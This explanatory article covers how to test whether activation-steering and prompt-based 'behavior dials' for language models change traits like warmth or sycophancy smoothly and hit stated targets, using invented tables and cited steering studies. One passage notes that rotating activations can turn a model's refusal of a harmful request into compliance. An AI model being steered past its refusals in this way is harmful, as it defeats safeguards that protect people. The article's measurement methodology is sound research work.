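# Measuring whether a behavior-control dial is smooth and calibrated

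## What a behavior dial is, and what smooth and calibrated mean

A behavior dial is a control that makes a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, show more or less of a trait such as warmth, formality or flattery. Some dials change the numbers inside the model while it writes, while others change only the instructions in the prompt.

Ordinary users now have such controls. According to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*, OpenAI announced settings on December 19, 2025 for characteristics such as warmth, enthusiasm and emoji use, with the options more, less and default. OpenAI's help page, *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, illustrates each direction with a sample answer to someone preparing for a job interview. OpenAI also says there that turning down the warmth should not change an answer's length or completeness.

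ChatGPT's warmth control has three positions, with no stated amount of warmth for each. Research dials usually use a range of numbers, and researchers often make much stronger claims about them. Knowing what the number does helps in understanding those claims.

### How a steering vector works

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before picking each token, it passes the text so far through a stack of layers. At every layer, it has a long list of numbers for each token, called activations. Steering is based on the idea that some traits correspond, at least roughly, to a direction in these activations.

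To find the direction, a researcher collects texts that show the trait and texts that do not, runs both sets through the model, and records the activations at one layer. The average over the texts with the trait minus the average over the texts without it is the steering vector, v. When the model later answers a new prompt, the researcher's code adds a multiple of v to the activations h at that layer. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write the step as

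h ← h + αv

where α is the coefficient, the number that sets how far the activations move and which way.

Real activations have thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose warm texts average (5, 2) and cold texts average (1, 4). Their difference is v = (4, −2). If a new prompt gives h = (2, 3), then α = 0.5 moves it to (4, 2) and α = −0.5 moves it to (0, 4). At α = 0, h doesn't change, and doubling α doubles the displacement. But the remaining layers and the choice of tokens are nonlinear, so doubling α is not guaranteed to make the text twice as warm.

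*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes two common recipes. Activation Addition takes the difference in activations between two contrasting prompts and adds it at one token position. Contrastive Activation Addition averages this difference over many pairs of prompts and adds the result at every position. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), a typical application, scales v to length 1 and adds it at layer 40, halfway through the network, so the later layers still act on it. The model always picks the most probable token, so any difference between two outputs comes from α alone. The run at α = 0 is the control.

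The same tests apply to other kinds of dial. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scales token probabilities. It measures how much a phrase like "friendly" shifts the log-probability of each next token, then multiplies that shift by a coefficient λ. Setting λ to 0 removes the phrase's effect, 1 leaves it unchanged and 3 exaggerates it. A third kind of dial scales weights, the model's learned parameters. *Personality Vector* (Sun, Baek and Kim, 2025) subtracts a base model's weights from those of a copy trained on a personality trait, then adds the difference back, multiplied by a number from 0.1 to 2.0. The same scaling works on an adapter, a small trained add-on. In *LARA* (2026), a coefficient of 0 gives the original model and 1 gives the fully adapted one. The simplest dial is a number in the prompt, such as "You are 70% Extraverted",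 which *Fusian* (Chen and Pan, 2026) tried as a baseline.

### The setting and the coefficient

The setting a user sees can differ from the coefficient applied internally, and how one maps to the other is a design choice. Zhang and colleagues give users a seven-point slider, whose position is the setting. The coefficient, λ, runs from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.5, so level 3 (λ = 1) is the ordinary prompt and level 7 (λ = 3) triples the phrase's effect. They chose this range after trying λ from −10 to 10. The effect stopped growing at about 3.33, which they rounded down to 3, and they dropped the negative values as too hard for users to interpret.

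One setting can also represent several internal quantities. Alexa+ users, for example, can pick a style such as Brief or Sweet, and Amazon's *Alexa+ can match your mood* describes each style as a combination of five dimensions, including formality, directness and humor.

You can infer very little about behavior from a coefficient alone. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) sweeps the coefficient, generating outputs at values from −5 to +5 on Llama-3.1-8B and from −200 to +200 on the Gemma-2 models, though the steering vector always has length 1. Much of that gap arises because activations are larger in some models. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) puts the size of the push on a common scale by dividing it by the typical size of the activations at the steered layer.

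The same inner strength can produce different amounts of a behavior in different models. In *Persona Dosing*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) let a user request a trait at a score out of 100 and look up the inner strength that should deliver it. Their inner strength is the time for which a learned transformation acts on the activations, but it has the same problem as α. A score of 40 for sycophancy (flattery and eager agreement) took a strength of 0.38 on Llama, 1.11 on Qwen and 0.30 on Gemma. After further training of the Qwen controller, the strength needed for a score of 60 fell from 1.49 to 0.87. A setting expressed in units of behavior therefore needs its own measured conversion for each model and trait, and an update to the system can make that conversion inaccurate.

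Image editing has the same split. *UniSlider* (Serrano-Lozano, Ceylan and colleagues, 2026) points out that most sliders for AI image editors just rescale an internal strength, so they inherit any unevenness in it. The paper's names for the resulting faults (dead zones, jumps and reversals) carry over to text fairly easily.

### Six claims in "it works like a dial"

*Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) shows how easily the claims run together. The researchers swept α for three personality traits and had a judge model, meaning a language model prompted to score texts, rate the outputs. They left out any setting that made perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text, more than 50% worse. Over the settings that remained the ratings moved steadily with α, and the paper concludes that the vectors act as "precise, continuous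 control knobs". The ratings are decent evidence for one thing a reader might take from that phrase. There are at least six:

1. The order is right. Raising the setting never lowers the intensity of the trait. A step up that does lower it is a reversal.
2. There are no dead zones or jumps. A dead zone is a stretch of settings over which the intensity hardly changes, and a jump is a short stretch over which it changes far more than elsewhere.
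3. The steps are even: equal steps in setting give equal steps in intensity.
4. Each setting hits its stated target. This is calibration.
5. The same setting means the same thing on different prompts.
6. Nothing else changes. The text stays coherent and still answers the request, at about the same length.

"Smooth" usually means the first two items on the list, and sometimes the third as well, but usage varies. *Evaluating the Smooth Control of Attribute Intensity in Text Generation with LLMs* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2024) includes calibration, consistency across prompts and relevance to the question in smooth control, so a dial must meet nearly every item on the list to be smooth in that sense.

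The invented scores below are for six dials that control warmth. Each has five settings, and the scores run from 0 to 100.

| | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 | Setting 4 | Setting 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated target | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 90 |
| Dial A | 10 | 40 | 25 | 70 | 90 |
| Dial B | 10 | 12 | 14 | 88 | 90 |
| Dial C | 10 | 24 | 40 | 62 | 90 |
| Dial D | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
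| Dial E, average | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 90 |
| Dial E, condolence note | 20 | 50 | 70 | 90 | 100 |
| Dial E, tax question | 0 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| Dial F, every prompt | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 90 |
| Dial F, coherence | 95 | 95 | 90 | 70 | 40 |

On dial A, warmth drops from 40 to 25 between settings 2 and 3. Anyone who compared only the two ends of the dial would miss this reversal. Anyone who relied on the correlation between setting and score would miss it too, because the correlation, which is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line, is still 0.92 for dial A. Sun and colleagues report correlations above 0.9 for their scaled personality weights, which is encouraging but doesn't rule out a reversal.

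Dial B's scores never fall as the setting increases, so its settings are in the right order, but it can't produce intermediate levels of warmth. Warmth barely changes up to setting 3, jumps by 74 points, and then stays flat, so the five settings act like an on/off switch. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) reports a similar pattern, in which the effect of one scaling factor on the model's internal state levelled off almost immediately. The researchers varied the number of steered layers instead, which gave a gradual change.

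Dial C has no flat stretch and no sudden jump, but its steps grow from 14 points to 28. A user who expects every notch to have the same effect as the first will overshoot near the top. No natural border separates an uneven step from a jump, so a tester has to choose a threshold, preferably before looking at the scores.

Dial D moves by exactly 10 points at every step, and its correlation is a perfect 1, but it hits its target only at the middle setting. Setting 1 is 20 points too warm and setting 5 is 20 points too cool, and the average error is 12 points. Dial A's average error is only 7 points, despite its reversal.

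Real dials have the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues had a judge model rate outputs from 1 to 7 and fitted a line to the ratings against the dial setting. With perfect calibration, the rating would rise by one for each step in the setting. It rose by 0.61 on average with their method and by 0.32 with numbers in a prompt.

A high correlation therefore does not show that a dial is accurate. *Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts* (2025) reports correlations, mostly above 0.85, between the trait values in a prompt and later questionnaire scores, and treats them as a sign that the model expresses traits at the requested intensities. Dial D would have a higher correlation and still miss four out of five targets. Chen and Pan report correlation and target error separately, and which method is better can depend on the measure. When they prompted gpt-5-mini to be more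 or less of a "Thinking" personality type, one style of prompt had both the higher correlation (0.68 against 0.59) and the larger error (18.9 points against 13.8).

Calibration only makes sense if there is a stated target. ChatGPT's "more warm" setting has a direction but no amount, so a tester can check whether ChatGPT is warmer than the default, but not whether it is warm enough. Jin and colleagues do set targets. When they requested sycophancy levels of 20, 40, 60 and 80 from Qwen, it averaged 12.9, 37.1, 56.3 and 80.5 on questions they had not used to set the dial.

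Those are averages, and they can hide differences between prompts. Dial E's average hits every target exactly, yet a condolence note at setting 2 comes out as warm as an answer to a tax question at setting 4. Zhou and colleagues therefore measure the spread of intensity across prompts at the same setting separately from the error of the average, and Jin and colleagues warn that individual answers can stray from the requested score. There is some theoretical reason to expect this variation. In the simplified model that Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyze, the probability of most tokens peaks at some α and then declines, and the location of the peak depends on the prompt, so no single α would be best for every prompt.

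Dial F hits its targets on every prompt, but its text loses coherence. Jin and colleagues require an average coherence of at least 75 out of 100. By that standard, dial F is usable only up to setting 3, and its accurate scores at 4 and 5 are worth little. Other qualities of the text can suffer too. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, asked models to rewrite texts along dimensions such as formality, reading difficulty and length. They split each error into miscalibration (too much or too little of the requested change) and side effects (changes nobody requested). The best model they tested had a median side-effect score of 0.718, on a scale where 0 means no side effects and 1 means only side effects.

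A dial can meet some of the six claims in the table and fail others, whatever their order. Some claims are linked, since a dial that hits all of its evenly spaced targets also has even steps. But a dial can have good order and terrible side effects, or the reverse. A dial that scored 50 at every setting would have no effect, yet it would never reverse, its steps would all be equal at zero, and it would leave the rest of the text unchanged. Any test of order or evenness therefore needs a second figure for how far the trait moves in total.

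### From coefficient to perceived strength

The strength of a trait can only be measured indirectly. The dial's setting selects a coefficient, the coefficient changes the text, and a judge model or a person scores the text. That score is a proxy for how strong the trait seems to a reader. Each of these steps can introduce error.

The conversion from setting to coefficient may be out of date, as with the retrained Qwen controller. Most systems also draw each token at random from the probable ones, so the same coefficient on the same prompt can give a warm answer once and a lukewarm one the next time. With only a handful of outputs per setting, this randomness can create a false reversal or hide a real one.

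Scoring can also distort the results. Zhang and colleagues checked their judge model on 126 outputs that three of the authors had also rated, and found moderate agreement, 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the judge rarely gave extreme ratings, it would flatten every line fitted to its ratings, and the judge, rather than the dial, could account for part of the gap between 0.61 and 1. The comparison with numbers in a prompt is probably more reliable than either figure alone, since the same judge rated both. Chang and colleagues chose traits that a fixed rule can measure, such as word count, so that scoring errors would not be mistaken for the model's errors, but no such rule exists for warmth.

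The last link, from score to perception, is the easiest to forget. Serrano-Lozano and colleagues wanted equal movements of a slider to produce changes that looked equal, so they compared several automatic measures of visual change with human judgments before choosing one. A 10-point rise on a judge model's warmth scale may be obvious to readers near the bottom of the scale but imperceptible near the top. Errors at different links can also cancel. If a judge model compressed high scores, the growing steps of dial C could come out nearly equal in score, even though people reading the text would still notice that the steps were uneven.

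## Why equal steps of the coefficient seldom give equal steps of behavior

Many behaviors, such as flattery, are either present in an answer or absent, so a dial changes the probability that they appear. Because that probability can't go below 0% or above 100%, equal steps of the coefficient must have less and less effect as the probability approaches either limit.

Log-odds give "equally hard" a precise meaning. If a behavior has probability p, its odds are p/(1 − p), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, and they equal 0 when p is 50%. Suppose that every unit of α adds the same amount, k, to the log-odds, which start at b when α is 0. Then

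log(p/(1 − p)) = b + kα

and solving for p gives

p = 1/(1 + e^−(b + kα))

This is the logistic function, whose graph is an S-curve. For a behavior that starts at 2%, the odds are 2/98, or about 0.02, and b is −3.9. If k = 1, each unit of α multiplies the odds by e, about 2.72.

| α | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −3.9 | −2.9 | −1.9 | −0.9 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
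| Probability (%) | 2 | 5 | 13 | 29 | 53 | 75 | 89 |
| Gain over previous step (points) | | 3 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 22 | 14 |

The fourth step adds about seven times as much as the first, although the coefficient increases by the same amount. The curve's slope is kp(1 − p), which is 25 points per unit at p = 50% but only about 2 points per unit at the starting value. Raising the coefficient on a dial like this never reduces the behavior, but equal steps have unequal effects, and a step has almost no effect near either end of the range.

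How much a step changes behavior depends as much on the starting probability as on the push. On a prompt where the behavior starts at 20%, the same dial raises it to 40, 65 and then 83%, so the first step adds 20 points instead of 3.

Researchers often summarize steering with a straight line, which is compatible with unequal steps in behavior when the line is fitted to logits. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses a common steerability score, the slope of a line fitted to the average logit difference at each coefficient. When a question has two possible answers, the difference between their logits is the log-odds of one against the other. A straight line on that scale is an S-curve in probability, so equal steps of the coefficient change the probability by unequal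 amounts.

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) is better counter-evidence. It fitted straight lines to the average responses of Llama-3.1-8B when steered along five moral dimensions, such as care and authority. All five fits had an R² of at least 0.90, where 1 means the line accounts for all the variation. This suggests that a line is a fair summary over the range tested. But an R² of 0.90 is a lenient standard for even spacing, because a line through the seven unevenly spaced probabilities in the table above has an R² of 0.95. A sweep can also stay in the middle of the S-curve, where the steps are nearly equal. Between 27% and 73%, the slope never drops more than about a fifth below its maximum.

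### What a simplified model predicts

So far, the constant push k is only an assumption. Taimeskhanov and colleagues instead derive the response from a simplified language model. Its vocabulary is divided into separate groups of tokens, one per concept, and each prompt contains tokens from a single group. A token is more likely after a prompt from its own group than after any other prompt, and the prompt's exact wording makes no difference. The model stores one freely learned list of numbers for each prompt, converts it to token scores in a single linear step, and has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly. The researchers acknowledge that real prompts mix concepts and that abstract concepts rarely correspond to a clearly defined set of words.

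Under these assumptions, steering multiplies the probability of each token z by e^(αM(z)), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 100%. M(z) measures how strongly the token is associated with the trait. It is the token's average log-probability after the prompts that show the trait, minus its average after the contrasting prompts.

In an invented example with three possible next words, each unit of α leaves the weight of "fine" unchanged, doubles that of "glad" and quadruples that of "ecstatic". The figures are percentages, each rounded separately.

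| α | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "fine" | 90 | 80 | 63 | 40 | 18 | 6 | 2 |
| "glad" | 9 | 16 | 25 | 32 | 29 | 21 | 12 |
| "ecstatic" | 1 | 4 | 11 | 28 | 52 | 73 | 86 |
| Either joyful word | 10 | 20 | 37 | 60 | 82 | 94 | 98 |

"Glad" becomes more likely up to α = 3 and then less likely, because "ecstatic" is gaining faster. In general, a token's probability rises while its M is above the average M of the tokens the model is currently likely to choose. Steering keeps raising that average, so it eventually exceeds the M of nearly every token. Only the tokens with the highest M keep becoming more likely, and tokens outside the target concept peak before those inside it. Measuring joy by counting the word "glad" would therefore show a reversal even if the dial were working properly.

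The probability of the whole concept changes more regularly. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that it always rises with α and follows a tanh curve, which is the logistic S-curve with its vertical axis rescaled. However, the horizontal axis may be stretched by different amounts in different places. The log-odds of the concept grow at a rate equal to the average M inside the concept minus the average M outside it, and both averages change with α. In the example, the odds of a joyful word grow 2.2-fold on the first step and 3.6-fold on the last. The constant push assumed earlier is the special case in which this rate never changes.

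The example also shows that the dial's apparent smoothness depends on the measure. Between α = 5 and α = 6, the chance of some joyful word rises by only about 4 points, so the step would look like a dead zone under a yes/no label. But the chance of "ecstatic" rises by 13 points, so a graded intensity score might still increase. Human ratings could follow a different curve from either.

Near α = 0, and only there, the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts ordinary text, grows in proportion to α², so doubling a small coefficient roughly quadruples the damage. The probability of the behavior changes roughly in proportion to α in the same region, so a small coefficient can shift the behavior with relatively little damage.

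The other result covers very large coefficients in real transformers, which rescale their activations to a standard size before producing an output. When α is huge, αv is much larger than everything that came from the prompt, so after rescaling only the direction of v is left. The next-token probabilities then approach fixed values that are the same for every prompt, and increasing α further has almost no effect.

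### How well the S-curve fits real models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to a model with 8 billion. They steered toward 12 concepts, including joy, evil and lying. To trace the concept curve, they generated 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every coefficient, and a judge model labeled the concept as present or absent in each completion.

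The probabilities of single tokens rose and fell as predicted when the researchers steered middle or late layers, and the loss was lowest at α = 0 in every model, also as predicted. The S-curve prediction held less consistently, and the appendix describes it as "more often true than false". The curves were cleaner for joy than for lying, and they were erratic when the researchers steered early layers. In some cases punctuation became the most probable token and the text became incoherent.

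One deviation came partly from how the judge scored the texts. When the researchers steered Gemma 3 1B toward evil, the curve rose, dipped, and rose again. The first rise came from texts with words like "cold" and "sad", which the judge had counted as evil, and a stricter judging prompt removed most of it. The original prompt also included an instruction to accept any related word, even in text that made no sense, so a high plateau on these curves could reflect mostly nonsense.

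The assumption of a constant push has had a more direct test. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat steering as a change in how strongly a model believes that it should be acting out a persona. They asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would say various statements, some typical of a psychopath or a narcissist, and read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" directly from the model. They also put up to 128 earlier questions in the prompt, each answered as the persona would answer it. Their formula is

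log-odds of the persona's answer = b + aα + (evidence from the examples)

where a is the push per unit of α, and the evidence grows more slowly than the number of examples.

For coefficients left out of the fitting, the correlation between predicted and observed probabilities averaged 0.98 across five personas. It was 0.97 or 0.98 on three other models, one of them with 70 billion parameters. But the S-curve held only for α between −3 and 3 for three of the personas, and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the other two. Beyond that, the probability drifted toward 50%, the level of guessing, so a user who kept turning the dial up would see the behavior fade. On another model, phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. A yes/no question is also about the easiest possible test, since the model needs to produce only one word. I expect free text to fit less well, as it did for Taimeskhanov and colleagues.

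Because of the evidence term, a prompt's content shifts the whole curve sideways. If the examples in the prompt add 2 to the log-odds, the behavior that started at 2% starts at 13%, and the first unit of α adds 16 percentage points instead of 3.

Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, measured this kind of slide by applying the same vectors in ordinary chat and in prompts that set the model up as an agent with tools. For Llama-3.1-8B, the coefficient at the halfway point of the curve rose from 4.84 in chat to 5.85 in the agent setting. For one vector on Qwen2.5-7B, it fell from 33.0 to 20.6. A comparison at a single coefficient can therefore mislead. With that Qwen vector, the effect on the agent ranged from 0.8 to 10 times the effect in chat, depending on the coefficient. In three of the five cases tested, the curve also changed shape rather than only sliding sideways.

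### When more steering gives less of the trait

Measured trait scores often fall at high coefficients instead of leveling off as an S-curve does. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviors, including personality traits, pirate-like personas, punctuation habits and impressions of public figures. They swept the coefficient from 1 to 20, and a judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100. Trait expression rose at small coefficients, peaked at low to moderate ones, and then declined, while coherence fell throughout.

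For most personas, the effect trended downward across the sweep. If a dial mapped its settings evenly onto coefficients from 1 to 20, turning it up would probably weaken the behavior over much of its range. The coefficient at which the effect peaks can also vary with the number of example texts used to build the vector. For a vegan persona, the effect of vectors built from more texts kept getting stronger at coefficients where the effect of those built from fewer had already declined.

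The paper's finding of an inverted U is safer than its findings about which behaviors respond best, which are less consistent. In its description of the sweep, personas such as pirates have higher peaks than personality traits, but their overall average is lower (67.1 versus 90.8).

Differences between the judges may partly explain why some results show a plateau and others an inverted U. Taimeskhanov and colleagues told theirs to accept any related word, even in gibberish, while Bas and Novak's scored how well the response showed the trait, using a separate rubric for each trait. Broken text could therefore score high under the first rule but low under the second.

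Warmth has a similar limit. In *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models* (2026), replies generally became more distant as the coefficient moved from 0 to 0.4 in either direction, with some small reversals. At 0.5, the distance stopped rising and coherence dropped, so the replies became vaguer instead of colder.

Other traits follow neither shape. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) found three patterns among five traits in one model. Autonomy and deference grew steadily, then suddenly collapsed. Eagerness to use tools got worse at intermediate strengths, then settled into a new behavior pattern at high ones. For persistence and risk calibration, steering suppressed the model's habit of asking the user but added no new behavior. Neither the length of the vector nor the layer predicted which pattern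 a trait would follow.

Published curves can omit a decline. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), which steers sycophancy, leaves degraded settings out of its plots, including some at ±500 on Qwen. That is reasonable for studying sycophancy, but someone building a dial needs to know which settings those are.

### Controls that act like switches

Some internal quantities are inherently poor dials. The effect of the scaling factor in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, for example, levelled off quickly. The factor multiplies each instruction token's key, a list of numbers that helps determine how much attention the model pays to that token.

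The way attention works likely explains this. The model converts attention scores to shares with an exponential formula, much like the one behind the S-curve. Suppose one instruction token has a score of 2 and ten other tokens have scores of 0. The instruction token's share is e²/(e² + 10), or 42%. Doubling its key doubles its score and raises the share to 85%. Tripling the key raises the share to 98%, which leaves almost no room for further increases.

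Varying the number of steered layers worked better, so a bad response curve can sometimes be a reason to control a different quantity rather than abandon the dial. However, only the change in the model's internal state was measured, and the text might not have changed as gradually.

The task can also produce abrupt changes in behavior. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, gave Llama 3.3 70B ten statements, five typical of extraverts and five of introverts, and asked it to pick the five that suited it best. As they raised α, the share of extraverted picks changed in steps, which occurred at unevenly spaced values of α.

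Behavior could change only in steps, since the model could pick only zero to five extraverted statements. A pick changes when α raises the model's preference for one statement above its preference for another, and the values of α where this happens need not be evenly spaced. Another steering vector gave more gradual transitions but was less reliable.

When the researchers added a description of an extraverted character to the prompt, α had no visible effect, so the dead zone covered the dial's whole range. The log-odds account offers a possible explanation. If the description raises the log-odds of an extraverted pick to 10 and the dial can subtract at most 4, the probability of that pick stays above 99%. The researchers could not push harder because the text turned to gibberish when α went above 0.4 or below −0.4.

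### How averages hide switches

The average over prompts can change smoothly with the coefficient even when the behavior on every prompt changes abruptly. In this invented example, each of five prompts switches from no trait to the full trait at a different coefficient.

| α | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Prompt 2 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
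| Prompt 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Prompt 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Prompt 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Average | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |

The average score rises by exactly 20 points at every step, but the score for each individual prompt jumps once, from 0 to 100, and is flat before and after. A user who chose α = 2 hoping for a score of 40 would get either 0 or 100.

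Averaging can produce an S-curve in the same way. If one of ten prompts switches at the first step, two at the second, four at the third, two at the fourth and one at the fifth, their average goes from 0 to 10, 30, 70, 90 and 100. An S-shaped average is therefore weak evidence that steering shifts the log-odds steadily on each prompt.

Real outputs sometimes split like this. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) looked for the steering strength at which a judge model's average score for the responses was 30 out of 100. Individual responses tended to be either mostly on topic or completely derailed, so few scored near the average. Bigelow and colleagues likewise note that their formula fits averages better than it fits the raw data.

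The split can also occur within one prompt. If the model samples its tokens at random, an average of 40 might come from answers that are all mildly warm, or from answers that are very warm 40% of the time and cold otherwise. Plotting a separate curve for each prompt and the spread of individual scores at each setting can distinguish these cases, if the sweep includes several outputs per prompt at every setting.

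## Setting up the sweep: settings, prompts and samples

A sweep begins with choosing a unit for the coefficient α, because a raw value means little outside the layer and model it was measured in. If the steering vector has length 1, α is the length of the push. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which steers a model that handles images and text toward emotions such as fear, reports average activation lengths of about 244 to 391 across three neighboring layers. A push of 50 is about 20% of the activation length at the low end of that range and 13% at the high end. Models can differ much more than layers do. *Your LLM, Your Style* uses coefficient ranges of ±5 on Llama and ±200 on Gemma.

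### Choosing a unit

The usual remedy is to divide the length of the push by the activation's length, or norm. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) does this because the norm grows with model size. Another option is to use the angle between the activation and the steering vector. The two-number example from the first section, with v = (4, −2) and h = (2, 3), shows how these units differ.

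| α | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steered activation | (2, 3) | (4, 2) | (6, 1) | (8, 0) |
| Push as a share of the original norm | 0% | 62% | 124% | 186% |
| Angle to v | 83° | 53° | 36° | 27° |
| Norm after steering | 3.6 | 4.5 | 6.1 | 8.0 |

Each half-unit increase in α adds the same 62% to the relative push, but the angle shrinks by 30°, then 17°, then 9°. Switching to angles can therefore change the shape of the response curve. Dividing by a fixed norm only rescales the curve's horizontal axis, so any dead zone remains.

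Researchers compute the norm fraction in two ways. *How Far Can You Steer?* divides the size of the push by the average norm at the layer, so every token gets the same push. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) scales the push to each token's own norm and sweeps the fraction from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. That range may be too wide for some models. In *FearCaut-Qwen*, a push equal to the full norm would be about seven times as large as the largest contrast in the data, which puts that contrast at about 14% of the norm. A sweep in steps of 0.1 has only one nonzero setting below that.

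*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) scales the steering coefficient α so that α = 1 moves an activation by the average gap between texts with the trait and texts without it. This makes the coefficient easy to interpret, but researchers have to measure the gap again for every trait and layer.

Two papers differ on how to compare layers within one model. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* compares them using the absolute length of the push and uses the norm fraction only to compare models. *How Far Can You Steer?* treats raw coefficients as not comparable between layers either, because activations change in size with depth. The second approach seems safer, since a push of the same absolute length is relatively stronger in layers with small activations.

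*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) supports using angles for the dial settings. Across seven models, simple classifiers recognized a concept about as well from an activation's direction as from the whole activation, while its norm alone was almost useless. Adding a fixed vector rotates each token's activation by an angle that depends on its norm and starting direction. Norms vary much more in Gemma than in Llama or Qwen, so a fixed vector probably rotates activations less uniformly in Gemma.

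The norm still affects fluency. When Aparin and Gaintseva rotated activations by large angles, allowing modest growth in the norm cut perplexity by a factor of up to 1.8 with little change in the trait. Anyone reporting a sweep over angles therefore has to state what happens to the norm.

If the dial is an angle, sweeping the full circle will eventually reverse the effect. Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, rotate activations within a plane, and in their sample outputs the model refuses a harmful request at 20°, complies at 200° and refuses again at 300°. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) swept the angle from −90° to +150° but moved sycophancy by only 2.2 percentage points on average.

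Another unit is the cosine of the angle. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) specify the cosine they want after steering in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*. Raising the cosine from 0 to 0.1 turns the activation by 6°, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 turns it by 26°.

For a dial that adds a vector, the norm fraction is the most practical choice. The tester should also record the layer, the raw coefficient, the vector's length and the average activation norm, so others can convert the results.

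### Finding the range

A coarse pass shows where the dial has any effect. *How Far Can You Steer?* first tried coefficients of −1 and +1 at every layer to find the layer where their results differed most, then tested nine coefficients from −2 to 2 at that layer and its neighbors.

When the right order of magnitude is unknown, the gaps between settings should widen as the settings increase. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) used coefficients of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 and 20. They steered individual features, which are directions that a separate network had extracted from the model's activations, and recorded the lowest coefficient that raised refusals by 10 percentage points. At one layer of a small Gemma model, that coefficient was 2, 3 or 5 for 87 of 100 features. A second pass should therefore concentrate on coefficients between 1 and 5.

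Another 12 features at that layer never reached the threshold. At a late layer of a larger model, 46 of 100 features did not reach it. Khan and colleagues found that strong negative steering reduced refusals for those 46, so those features did have an effect. If a coarse sweep shows no change, its range may just be too narrow.

The second pass adds settings where the curve is steep, which for a yes/no behavior is usually the middle. One simple rule is to add a setting halfway between any two neighbors whose scores differ by more than 15 points. On the S-curve from the previous section, a coarse pass at 0, 2, 4 and 6 gives scores of 2, 13, 53 and 89%. Repeating the rule until no gap exceeds 15 points adds settings at 2.5, 3, 3.5, 4.5 and 5, for nine in total.

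Some settings should stay in the flat regions, since a reversal can occur there too. The sweep should also extend past the point where the text starts to break down, so the tester knows where the usable range ends. These settings are only for measurement, and the ones users will see are chosen later.

Every sweep needs a setting of zero, run through the same code as the others, to show how much of the trait the model has without steering. Negative values make sense if the trait has an opposite, as warmth does, or if the dial should be able to suppress it. Negative values need their own measurements because the effects of steering in the two directions are often asymmetric. *How Far Can You Steer?* compared the two directions on open-ended prompts, using strengths chosen on multiple-choice questions. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 4.

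| | Negative steering | No steering | Positive steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Only sycophancy followed the right order, and even there negative steering had twice the effect of positive steering. Steering in either direction increased hallucination, but you would not see this by comparing only the two ends.

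### Choosing prompts

The sweep should include prompts that invite the trait, neutral prompts and prompts that resist it. For warmth, a message from someone whose dog has died invites it, a request to convert a recipe to metric units is neutral, and a request for a blunt list of faults in a contract resists it. The extravert description that Frising and Balcells added to their prompt resisted the trait they were testing and caused a dead zone, which a sweep without that description would have missed.

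Each group needs its own response curve, because averages can hide prompts that respond in the wrong direction. In *Steering Vector Fields for Context-Aware Inference-Time Control in Large Language Models*, Li, Li and Huang (2026) steered Llama 2 toward "myopic" answers, which favor quick rewards. The share of myopic answers rose from 56.6% to 74.2%, even though steering pushed only 48.2% of the questions in the intended direction. On the rest, the preference for the myopic answer stayed the same or weakened, but rarely enough to change the model's choice. Fitting a separate slope to each prompt reveals which ones didn't respond as intended.

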